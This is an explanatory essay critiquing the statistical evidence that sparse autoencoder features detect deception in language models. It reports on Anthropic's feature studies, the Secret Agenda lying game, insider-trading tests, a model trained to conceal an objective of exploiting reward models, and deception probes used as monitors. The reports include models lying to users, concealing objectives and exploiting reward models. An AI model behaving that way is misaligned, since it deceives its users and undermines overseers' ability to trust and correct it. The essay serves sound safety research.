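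In one search, the researchers looked for features related to Claude's idea of itself. They asked it four questions, such as "How do you feel?", and removed features that were also active on a question about the weather. Their table of the 12 top features includes one for an artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and others for ghosts, being trapped, quotation marks, negation and service work. If they had reported only the features for AI, ghosts and being trapped, readers would have had a much more alarming impression. They also pointed out that a feature for dangerous AI could be active simply because Claude was about to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

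The paper's appendix lists 90 features that may matter for safety, 22 from the smallest dictionary and 68 from the largest. It puts ten under deception and social manipulation and seven under power-seeking, but some fit these headings poorly. The deception group includes a feature for text that expresses an opinion and another for expressions of empathy, which the main text presents as an example of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The power-seeking group includes features for political revolution and for mentions of harm such as credit card theft.

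Names in the main text can also be more dramatic than the descriptions in the appendix. The main text relates one feature to the production of biological weapons, but the appendix describes it as "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". Another feature is named "Treacherous turns", a term in AI safety for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its makers. The appendix describes it as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". In the printed examples, a company changes its behaviour after completing a takeover, an online platform adds advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor breaks a promise once the accused has confessed. None of these examples is about an AI, so only the name connects the feature to AI, though it may well respond to betrayal in general.

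The researchers also steered Claude with many of these features by holding a feature's activation at a multiple of its highest observed value. Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user when the secrecy feature was held at five times its maximum. A feature for sycophantic praise, at the same strength, made Claude tell a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. A feature for scam emails, at ten times its maximum, made Claude write a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do.

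In another experiment, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, but a model of its kind cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. The researchers noticed that a feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. This was their only case study of Claude saying something untrue without steering, and neither of the two features they reported is on their deception list.

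Templeton and colleagues were not surprised that safety features exist, given Claude's training data. They wrote that their work does not show that any of the features is useful for safety, and that when the features are active matters more than the fact that they exist. People who later described these results as the discovery of deception inside a model claimed more than Templeton and colleagues did.

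### What a trials factor would need

To calculate a trials factor, a reader needs to know how many places the researchers looked and how they decided what counted as a find. Templeton and colleagues give the size of the dictionaries but don't say how many places they looked.

| Needed for the correction | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Live features | About 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million in the three dictionaries |
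| Layers searched | One |
| Prompts tried | No total |
| Candidate features examined and rejected | No number |
| Concepts searched for | No list, but the 90 features fall under 11 headings |
| Rule for deciding that examples fit a name | A rating scale, applied to four simple features and a random sample |
| Steering attempts | No total; strengths typically from −10 to 10 times the maximum |

Without these numbers, we can make only rough estimates, which depend on what is claimed about a feature. The weakest claim is that its strongest examples share a theme. Suppose the theme is concealment, which one text in 100 involves. If the feature's 20 strongest examples were random texts, the probability that all 20 involved concealment would be 10⁻⁴⁰, too low for such a feature to be likely in a dictionary of any realistic size.

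Chance matches are more likely to look convincing if a paper prints only the examples that fit. The probability that at least five of 20 random texts involve concealment is about 1.4 in a million. Among 12 million such features, about 16 would have at least five suitable examples, and each would look convincing if a researcher printed only five of those. Templeton and colleagues print about five examples per feature and describe them as representative of the top 20. They also published a larger, randomly sampled set for each feature, so readers can check for this kind of selection.

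Chance is therefore a weak objection to the claim that Claude 3 Sonnet has features for betrayal or secrecy as topics. It is a stronger objection to the steering results, since nobody outside the team knows how many attempts failed. If each attempt at strong steering had a 1% chance of producing, by luck, an answer that seems to fit the feature's name, trying 90 features at five strengths each would produce four or five such answers on average. Some of the published outputs, such as the scam email, are too specific to dismiss in this way, but a count of failed attempts would have been better evidence than another successful example.

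The researchers did not test whether any of these features is active when Claude itself deceives, so no statistical correction can support that claim. They chose their examples from web pages and other public texts, and left out the kind of user-assistant dialogue that Claude was trained on. A feature for lies by an AI assistant and a feature for stories about liars could therefore have had the same 20 strongest examples.

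### Why the strongest examples mislead

A feature's strongest examples are a tiny and unusual part of its activity. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, a billion tokens of text contain 10,000 activations, and the top 20 are 0.2% of them. A name based on those 20 may describe the rest badly.

Templeton and colleagues tested the labels of four features with simple meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and found that the labels fit weak activations less well than strong ones. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (the feature's description had nothing to do with the text) to 3 (it fit the highlighted words cleanly). The researchers chose these features because they were easy to rate. They published no such ratings for the deception features, which are more abstract and so probably harder to describe accurately.

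Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature usually activates on text unrelated to the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, points out that Claude 3 Opus rated the text at the feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimated by eye from the published graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of activations.

The same critique considers a company that uses the "code error" feature as an alarm and shuts down an AI whenever the feature is active too often. There would be too many false alarms, because the feature is also active on many things other than errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss real errors that activate the feature weakly. A feature for deception would have the same problem, with more serious consequences.

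One reader replied that it would be fairer to weight activations by strength, because removing weak ones harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones. If the top 10% of activations are ten times as strong as the others, they make up 53% of the feature's total activity, and the name looks much more accurate. This is a good argument that the name describes what the feature mostly contributes to the model, but it does not help someone who sees the feature active at moderate strength in a transcript and wants to know what that means.

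The code error feature also shows how much better a case report can be when it tests alternative explanations. Templeton and colleagues first saw the feature respond to a misspelled variable in Python, then tested it on new text. It was active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on a misspelling in ordinary English, so it was not a general typo feature. It was also active on division by zero, so it did not require a typo. They report no comparable series of tests for the deception features. Such tests could have compared a lie with an honest statement about lying, and a surprise party with a fraud.

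Responses to images provide independent evidence for a few safety features. The SAEs were trained only on text, but the feature for hidden backdoors in software was also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery concealing a USB drive. A feature that only detected words such as "backdoor" should not have responded to those pictures. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, so the result does not show how often the feature responds to harmless images.

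One might also expect a real feature to reappear when researchers train another dictionary on the same model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* found counterparts for only seven of the smallest dictionary's 22 safety features among those listed from the largest. A reader objected that the published list was not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a full search would find at least some of the others. The count also depends on how one reads the labels. *Comments* found no counterpart for "Betrayal, double-crossing, and friends turning on each other", but the largest dictionary's "Treacherous turns" seems a reasonable candidate. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the features are unstable, and comparing the features' activations would be more informative than comparing their labels.

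### Coffee, coffins and other replications

Claude's activations are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the original study. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt repeated its main steps on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). They used a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 features per layer. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

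The basic results held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The researchers wrote sentences for each of the four levels of Anthropic's rating scale, and the feature's activation rose with each level. Steering the model by strengthening this feature changed its completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

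Other labels were wrong in ways that a reader of the strongest examples could easily miss. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead. The feature seems to detect the letters "coff", and probably got its label because coffee is much more common than coffins in ordinary text. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on the exposure of a photograph, and one labelled as Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals".

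The coffin example comes from layer 29, close to the model's output, where features often relate to particular words. Anthropic chose the middle layer partly to find more abstract features. But the exposure and Morocco features come from layer 18, near the middle, so the choice of layer does not fully explain the errors.

The labels also described the differences between features poorly. Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their labels. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fit its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for a feature about cafés. After they adjusted for the features' different ranges, the matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. One of the five features, for drinks such as wine and coffee, did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate on "We drank poison".

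A few features were active on almost every token. One, labelled as discussion of climate change, was active on 97% of all tokens. If a feature like that were labelled as deception, it would be active during nearly every lie and nearly every honest answer. A researcher who checked only the lies would take its activity as confirmation of the label.

The effect of steering depended on its strength. When the researchers strengthened a tennis feature and prompted the model with "My favorite sport is", the answer changed from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and began to damage the grammar at 8. The paper shows only one continuation for each setting, and the model chose words with some randomness, so the change to soccer may mean very little.

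Ronge and colleagues worked with a small model and everyday concepts, and did not test deception in their main experiments. They also chose their failures by hand, much as other researchers choose successes, so their results do not give an error rate for labels. They defend this by arguing that a method intended for safety should not have failures that are so easy to find. That is a reasonable argument against trusting labels without further tests, but it does not show that most labels are wrong. Coffee is also an easy case, since anyone can check whether a text mentions it. Whether a text is deceptive often depends on what the speaker knows, which a short excerpt does not show.

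### Thirty-eight models that lied in a game

To test deception labels properly, a researcher needs a model that is lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues based their lying game, Secret Agenda, on the party game Secret Hitler. The model reads an invented record of five rounds, in which it is secretly the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win.

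The researchers report that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lied in every trial, while Grok 3 lied in only two of ten. To check whether the political theme caused the lying, they wrote a version about snails and slugs, and all six models they tried lied in that one too. Other versions used teams such as Day and Night. But in a version with Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted that it belonged to the Liars.

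All 38 models lied at least once, but this doesn't show that they lie often. A model that lies only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. Some models had only two trials, and two lies out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 22%. The researchers also lost some records when a website they used closed. Still, they needed only some clear lies for the next step, and the game provided them.

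The features for the test on Gemma 2 were found by searching the labels of a public dictionary of about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". The two features labelled as deception were mostly inactive, as were those for falsehoods in political speech and misinformation in the news. The only exception was the secrecy feature.

That exception may not be evidence that the feature tracks deception. The game is about secret roles, so a secrecy feature might be just as active when a model answers honestly, and the paper gives no comparison with honest answers. It is also hard to interpret why the other four features were inactive. The rules of the game discuss deception openly, so a feature for deception as a topic ought to be active on them, whatever the model writes afterwards. If the four features were inactive on the rules too, their labels are poor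 even as descriptions of a topic. The paper does not report activations for the rules and the model's responses separately.

The researchers also gave Gemma lies from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its managers. The same features did not activate on these examples. Here Gemma was only reading lies and had no reason to deceive anyone, so the result suggests that the features often fail to activate on deception even in text written by another model.

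DeLeeuw and colleagues used the snail version of the game in the steering tests that failed to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. They selected features for deception, identity and hidden agendas by hand, and turned them down and up as far as Goodfire's software allowed. This sometimes changed the wording of the lie and sometimes made the answer incoherent. Steering identity features could reduce the answer to repetitions of "I am".

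An appendix mentions three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying, but badly damaged the text. Strengthening a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations made the model write confessions that read like public apologies. A feature for people who fall for tricks could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not. With more than 100 features and two extreme settings for each, chance would produce a couple of such effects even if only 1% of settings disrupted the model's behaviour in a relevant way. The confessions support this explanation, since the label of the feature that produced them is unrelated to honesty.

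The failures need the same caution as the exceptions, because the paper does not say how many times the researchers ran each setting. If suppressing a feature reduced the rate of lying from 100% to 80%, a single run would still show a lie four times out of five, and ten runs would all show lies about one time in nine. The experiment is good evidence that none of these features alone controls whether the model lies, but it can't exclude smaller effects.

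The deception in this game may also be unusual, because bluffing is an ordinary move and the prompt strongly encourages it. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that they cannot draw conclusions about spontaneous deception. A model may represent a bluff in a party game differently from a lie to a user who trusts it, so a deception feature that was inactive during the game might be active when the model lies to a user.

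### The insider-trading contrast

The study's insider-trading experiment looked more successful. The researchers combined phrases from the earlier insider-trading study into 149 prompts and gave them to Llama 70B. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the illegal trade, identified it without making it, or did anything else, which they counted as a refusal. Most were refusals. They then compared every feature's average activation in the trades and the refusals, this time without selecting features by label. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters.

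DeLeeuw and colleagues concluded that unlabelled activations can reveal what labelled deception features miss. However, the features that best separated the groups were for securities, transactions and data fields, which may only reflect how much a text was about placing an order. These features also came from the SAE for Llama 8B, although the 70B model produced the responses.

The researchers compared illegal trades with refusals, not lies with honest answers. A model that makes an illegal trade breaks a rule, but it deceives someone only if it then hides what it did. The wording of the prompts may also have confounded the comparison. If a particular phrase made the model more likely to trade, every feature that responds to that phrase would help to separate the groups. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to compare trades and refusals that followed the same wording, or test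 the features on prompts made from new phrases.

Neither the game nor the trading experiment produced a feature that had a deception label and was also active when a model deceived. In the game, the researchers started from labels and found that the labelled features were mostly inactive. In the trading experiment, they started from a difference in behaviour, and the features they found had labels unrelated to deception. The trading experiment therefore doesn't show that SAEs detect deception in finance but miss it in games.

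### Bad labels or missing representations?

The results from the game may be due to faulty labels. Llama and Gemma may well represent their own lies, but in features that a labelling model described as something else or in combinations of several features. DeLeeuw and colleagues consider this likely and suspect the labelling process in particular.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) gives some evidence for the reply. It reports that a model's activations before a decision can be used to predict whether it will go on to behave deceptively. Steering the activations in runs that seemed likely to become dishonest made more of them end honestly, although stronger steering produced more invalid results. The experiments covered only one family of models and defined deception by behaviour, so the signal may not represent an intention to deceive. Still, they show that a model may have an internal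 sign of a coming lie even if a few labelled features are inactive.

Deception labels are sometimes informative too. The deception-related features that Berg and colleagues used to change a model's claims about consciousness also affected its score on a test of truthfulness. The model scored 0.44 when they suppressed the features and 0.20 when they strengthened them. This suggests that such features can affect accuracy even if they do not control deliberate lying. The comparison does not show whether suppression raised the score or strengthening lowered it, and strengthening a feature can also make answers worse by disrupting the model in general.

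The problem may also be that the SAE has no feature for the model's own lies, either because they were too rare in the SAE's training text or because they take too many forms for one feature to capture. In that case better labels would not help, though a larger dictionary or one trained on more suitable text might.

The reply supports the idea that models represent deception, but not the features that researchers have reported. If a feature labelled "deception" is inactive while the model lies, and another feature represents the deception instead, the labelled feature is still a false discovery because it doesn't indicate lying. A safety monitor built from features chosen by keyword would then track the wrong ones. To find the right ones, researchers have to ignore the labels and compare how active every feature is when a model lies and when it tells the truth.

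## Statistical comparisons of deceptive and honest text

Comparing each feature's activity on deceptive and honest text produces a statistical test result for each feature, so corrections for multiple comparisons apply directly. Studies of deception rarely use these corrections. One study that did reported 43 features, which show how a feature can pass a strict correction and still have little to do with deception.

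### A model trained to hide its objective

Anthropic and its collaborators have released a version of Llama 3.3 70B that they trained to have a hidden objective. The model exploits known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and conceals this when asked. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up his earlier search for features that are more active in answers that hide the objective than in answers that admit it.

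The search used 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one concealing the objective and the other confessing it. Hoffend ran each answer through the model without the prompt, averaged the layer 50 activations over all the answer's tokens, and passed the average through a public SAE with 65,536 features. He then ran a t-test on each feature. He reported that 54 features had a p-value below 0.001, 43 of which passed the Bonferroni limit of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

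Chance alone should have produced more than 54 features with p-values below 0.001. With 65,536 valid tests, about 66 unrelated features would fall below 0.001, and nearly all of them would miss the Bonferroni limit. Hoffend found only 11 features between the two limits, about as many as chance would produce in 11,000 valid tests. Most of the features therefore either had no usable test or got p-values that were too high.

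Many features were probably inactive on every answer. Such a feature has no variance, so the t-test returns no p-value for it. Averaging over tokens before applying the SAE makes this more common. Suppose the encoder's sum for a feature is 5 on one token and −1 on 99 others. The feature would be active on one token if the SAE were applied to each token separately, but the average is −0.94, so the SAE returns zero. The t-test is also conservative for features that are rarely active. If a feature is active on ten of the 7,146 answers and all ten conceal the objective, its p-value is still no lower than about 0.0016.

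Another likely cause is that the code ran unpaired tests, although Hoffend had described them as paired, an error he acknowledges in the follow-up. An unpaired test ignores that two answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so it overestimates the noise. If a feature's activations on the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the expected number of chance results with p-values below 0.001 falls from 66 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 reduces it to about 15.

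These flaws make the tests too strict, so they are no reason to doubt the 43 features, and paired tests might have found more. But the count seems to contain a mistake. Hoffend listed five features as examples of those that passed, and one of them has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, which is about six times the limit and becomes 0.29 after correction for 65,536 tests.

Another of the five features, with a p-value of 3.95 × 10⁻⁷, passes the significance threshold only if the search counts as a single analysis. Hoffend also tried averaging over whole conversations, which removed the effect, probably because the text that both versions share diluted the difference. Counting both analyses lowers the threshold to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, slightly below this feature's p-value.

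The p-values may be too low because the tests treat the pairs as independent. If many of the 3,573 pairs concern the same bias or share a template, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) avoids this problem in experiments on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 by resampling whole scenarios instead of single answers. The researchers also registered groups of hypotheses in advance and applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction within each group. This correction compares the smallest p-value with α/*N*, the next with α/(*N* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer null hypotheses.

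### Stock phrases and polite deflection

With 3,573 pairs, even a small difference can have a tiny p-value. The most significant of Hoffend's listed features, number 6725, has a p-value of 5.3 × 10⁻³⁰, but the difference is only about 0.27 standard deviations. If activations followed a bell curve, a concealing answer would score higher than a confession about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For feature 53054, the difference is about 0.15 standard deviations. The differences for all five listed features are well below half a standard deviation, so none of the features would be much use for judging a single answer.

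Hoffend read the texts that activated some of these features most strongly. Feature 6725 was active on stock self-descriptions, such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…". Feature 53054 was active on answers that praise the question and then avoid it. Concealing answers contain more of these phrases than confessions do, so the features may well respond to the phrases rather than the concealment. The model was also only processing the answers, without a prompt, and was not deciding whether to deceive anyone.

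In the first of two controls, Hoffend repeated the test on answers that differed in whether they exploited the biases but concealed nothing. The features no longer differed significantly between the two sets, with p-values above 0.5, so they do not respond to every difference between the answers this model was trained to prefer and those it was trained to avoid. But the control would detect a politeness feature only if one set of answers was more evasive than the other. A better test would compare evasive answers about the hidden objective with equally evasive answers about something harmless.

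The second control used the original Llama model, which had never been trained to conceal anything. The follow-up added two intermediate stages of training. The texts were the same each time, so any change in the results must come from the model. The table shows how much more active each feature was on concealing answers than on confessions.

| Feature | Original Llama | After reading about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questioning |
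|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 53054 (praise, then deflection) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that deflection features emerge only when the model learns to resist questioning. That fits feature 6725 well but feature 53054 less well. Half of feature 53054's final difference was already present in the original Llama, which had nothing to hide, so that half must come from the wording.

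Feature 33404 is harder to explain. Its difference was largest after the model had read about the biases but before it learned to exploit or conceal anything. Hoffend suggests this was a crude signal to hide something, but a feature that tracks concealment should respond most in the model that conceals. Feature 57634 changed direction twice, and its p-value in the original search, 0.0014, was too high for it to be one of the 43.

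The results for feature 6725 are the best evidence that training changed something inside the model. But a model that has learned to write certain phrases may represent them more strongly, whatever their purpose.

### Comparing features with artificial copies

Hoffend's tests looked at each feature separately. A method called Model-X knockoffs instead asks whether a feature helps to predict the label once all the other features are known. It works in four steps:

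1. Generate an artificial copy of every feature, called its knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the features and the copies together.
3. For each feature, compute Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient in that model and β̃ⱼ is its copy's.
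4. Choose the smallest threshold *t* at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −*t*) / (number with W ≥ *t*) is at most the target false discovery rate, and report the features with W ≥ *t*.

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score lower than its copy as higher, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −*t* therefore estimates the number of irrelevant features with W above *t*.

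Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, of which he tested the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features with a W of at least 0.158. For the ratio to stay below 10%, at most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or less.

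About 13 of the 129 selected features may be false. Enkhbayar writes that "at most 10%" are false, but the method limits only the expected share, so the share in any one analysis can be higher. He also concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment, which is a reasonable estimate, and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which does not follow.

Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information beyond the other features. Suppose two features are active on insults and always have the same activation. Each is strongly related to negative reviews, but neither adds anything once the other is known, so both count as irrelevant. When a large dictionary splits a theme into similar features, knockoffs may therefore discard most or all of them. This is useful for finding a small set of predictors, but a safety researcher would not want to dismiss ten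 deception features just because they resemble each other.

A feature that isn't selected may also be relevant. In Enkhbayar's study, 332 of the 512 values of W were positive, so at most 180 were negative. If irrelevant features are evenly divided between positive and negative, there are at most about 360 of them. That leaves at least 150 relevant features, or 30%. This estimate is probably too low, because the W of a weakly relevant feature is negative nearly as often as positive.

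Enkhbayar's method of building the copies makes weak features even harder to detect. A single number limits how much every copy can differ from its original, and that number is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. When some features nearly duplicate others, this eigenvalue is close to zero. The copies are then almost identical to the originals, so even a relevant feature can hardly score higher than its copy.

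Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative W as misleading patterns that the method correctly rejected. But irrelevant features get negative values by chance, and the method relies on this to set its threshold. A feature may have a W of −0.445 only because its copy happened to score higher. He reports only one random draw of the copies. With another draw, different features might have had the lowest values, and the method might have selected a somewhat different set.

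The guarantee also requires the copies to have the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features followed a multivariate normal distribution, which he calls a surrogate. Real SAE activations are never negative and are often zero. Two of his ten top-ranked features were active on 5% and 7% of sentences, whereas their copies would have had non-zero values on almost every sentence. If the regression can distinguish a feature from its copy for reasons unrelated to sentiment, more than 10% of the selected features may be false discoveries.

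A search for deception can also miss rare features. The method as Enkhbayar used it needs more texts than features, so he kept only 512 features. He chose them without looking at the labels, so the choice does not bias the result, but it would probably exclude a feature for a rare kind of lie. Testing every feature in the SAE that Hoffend used this way would require more than 65,536 labelled texts.

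### Choosing and testing features on the same texts

The best of many features unrelated to deception will always look good on the texts used to choose it. In a dictionary of 128,000 such features, the one that best separates 20 deceptive from 20 honest texts will typically show a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations. A plot of that feature would look like strong evidence, but the difference would disappear on new texts.

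Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used the same data to choose features and to plot them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether statements were true or false. One prompt described the model as an honest assistant and told it to assess the statement correctly. Another described it as dishonest and told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. For each layer of Llama, they plotted the two features, out of about 128,000, whose average activation differed most between the prompts. They did not correct for the size of the search. In layers 16 and 32, the plots showed the two prompts almost completely separated, and the researchers call such features "deception-associated".

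Chance is unlikely to explain such a clear separation. With 1,000 statements under each prompt, even the best of 128,000 unrelated features would differ between the prompts by only about 0.2 standard deviations. New statements under the same two prompts would almost certainly show the same pattern, but the features could be responding to the word "dishonest" or to the instruction to answer incorrectly. Adding statements would not help tell these explanations apart, because the study uses only one pair of prompts.

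A third, neutral prompt makes the simplest version of this objection less likely. It left out the description of the assistant as honest, and the features as a whole hardly changed (cosine similarity above 0.95), so a few words about honesty are not enough to cause a large shift. But the deceptive prompt also changed the task. The model had to work out the right answer and then give the opposite one, which a pupil might do in a logic exercise without deceiving anyone.

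The study's data would allow a better comparison. Gemma 2 9B judged 79% of one set of varied claims correctly under the honest prompt and 43% under the deceptive one. If it had reversed every answer, it would have been right only 21% of the time, so it must have kept its original answer on at least a fifth of the claims. Comparing the kept answers with the reversed ones, all under the deceptive prompt, would show whether a feature responds to the false answer or to the instruction to give one.

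The usual way to guard against chance findings is to choose features on one set of texts and test them on another. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* with headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches, to learn, for example, which properties of a headline attract clicks. For each dataset, they trained a small SAE on numerical summaries of the texts and used a regression to pick 20 features that predicted the outcome. A language model then labeled each feature with a phrase such as "asks a question directly to the reader".

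The next step tested the labels rather than the features. Another language model read texts that had not been used in the selection and marked whether each label applied. The researchers then checked whether these marks predicted the outcome. With 20 labels per dataset, the Bonferroni threshold was 0.0025, and 45 of the 60 labels passed. A label that describes its feature badly would usually fail this test, but retesting the feature would not reveal the problem.

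Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much weaker a label's link to an outcome can be than its feature's. They define a feature's separation as the difference in the average outcome between texts where it is active and texts where it is not, for an outcome between 0 and 1. If feature and label are both rare, their separations differ by at most about one minus the lower of the label's precision and recall. For example, if precision and recall are both 90% and the feature's separation is 0.3, the label's separation is at least about 0.2. The guarantee is of little use for weak effects, and most of the successful headline labels had separations between 0.09 and 0.16.

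Labels written from the test data can also introduce bias. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) therefore splits its 1,200 sequences, using 60% to train SAEs, 20% to choose each feature's concept and the last 20% to judge it. Neither the SAEs nor the concepts are fitted to the texts that decide whether a feature passes.

Another valid approach, used by Carlson (2025) in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, is to test every feature on all the texts without splitting them and correct for the whole dictionary. His method controls the probability of *k* or more false discoveries, for a small *k* that the researcher chooses. It resamples the data to allow for correlations between features, so it can detect more than a Bonferroni correction. He also suggests preregistering the choice of SAE.

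Choosing features on half of the texts and testing them on the other half loses little statistical power. Suppose a researcher has 200 texts of each kind and 65,536 features. If the researcher tests every feature on all the texts, a feature with a true difference of about 0.48 standard deviations has an even chance of passing the Bonferroni limit. If the researcher instead picks the top 100 features on one half and tests only those on the other, the difference has to be about 0.52 standard deviations for the same even chance. The second half can also come from a different source, so the researcher can detect some confounds as well as chance finds.

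*VFUSE* (2026) tested 12,288 SAE features from a protein model for links to virulence, the ability of a protein to help a microbe cause disease, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%. It also trained classifiers on the features and tested them on held-out proteins, once after a random split and once after a split that kept related proteins together. A random split can put close relatives in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by recognising protein families rather than virulence.

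The researchers measured the probability that a virulent protein scores higher than a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. At the best layer, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.82 when they kept each protein family on the same side of the split. At an earlier layer, it was just 0.59 under this stricter split, and the gap between the two splits was largest there. A deception study could apply the same control by keeping all texts about one scenario, or from one prompt template, on the same side of the split.

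### When a word separates the groups

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows that a single word can mislead a feature search even after correction for multiple comparisons. The study looked for features that were more active when GPT-2 small, an early language model, made mistakes. Each prompt named two people, said that one gave something to the other, and left out the recipient's name for the model to fill in. The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts. Of the SAE's 24,576 features, 146 passed the Holm-Bonferroni correction, and 105 differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations between failures and successes.

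The top feature differed by 2.93 standard deviations. Its label referred to cryptographic keys, which seemed unrelated to the task. However, 45 of the prompts were about someone handing over "the keys", and the feature barely activated on the others. The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts but on only 19 of the remaining 255, so the feature had detected a word that happened to coincide with failure. The next nine features had nearly the same difference, so they may well have responded to the same prompts.

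The researchers repeated the study with four other random sets of prompts. The model still failed on most of the prompts about keys, but this feature ranked first in only one of the five runs. A search for deception features could have a similar problem if most of the lies in the dataset are about money. Trading vocabulary may have shaped DeLeeuw and colleagues' insider-trading contrast in this way.

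Researchers can test for such a confound by inserting the suspected words into neutral text, as Ma and colleagues did for reasoning features. They placed three words at the start of the text, scattered them through it or used them to replace other words. They also inserted short phrases and words with their usual context. For each feature, they kept the method with the largest effect.

This choice makes the test severe. A feature counted as affected if its activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and 74% of candidates met that threshold across the 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset in the main experiments. At a threshold of 0.8, 44% still did, which is a large share given that the researchers had only added a few words to texts that contained no reasoning. The average effect of the insertion was 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations, similar to the original difference of 0.7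 to 1.0 between reasoning and other text.

A feature that tracks deception might also activate on the word "lie", so activation on a word does not prove that the feature tracks only that word. Counterexamples are better evidence, and Ma and colleagues found them for all 248 of the remaining features they examined. For each feature, a language model had up to ten rounds to write text without any reasoning that raised the activation above half its previous maximum, and to reword reasoning so that the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

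The insertion test would be easy to apply to Hoffend's features. If adding "That's an excellent question" to a confession raises feature 53054 as much as concealment does, the phrase is enough to explain the result.

Similar tests exist for deception probes, which are classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, without an SAE. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind claims of misalignment, describes a set of honest texts that look deceptive because the model is being sarcastic, has been told to give only wrong answers, is playing a medieval peasant with false beliefs, or is translating someone else's lie. The probes often raised false alarms on these texts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight published probes on personas who contradict known facts, and finds that the probes' ability to separate lying from other concepts depends on what their training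 data contained. SAE features chosen by comparing the same kinds of text are likely to have the same weakness.

Astronomers recently argued over rival explanations of this kind. Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, reported three-sigma evidence of dimethyl sulfide or a related molecule, both possible signs of life, on a distant planet. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) combined these data with earlier observations and found no significant evidence for either molecule. According to *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025), ethylene and chloroethane explained the data at least as well, and only 12.5% of the ways of grouping the measurements by wavelength supported the claim. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*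 (2026) tested many more molecules. In one version of the data, 19 passed its threshold and dimethyl sulfide ranked 12th, but in another version only three of those 19 passed. A researcher who finds that a feature separates lies from honest answers should likewise check how well it separates texts by politeness, topic or length.

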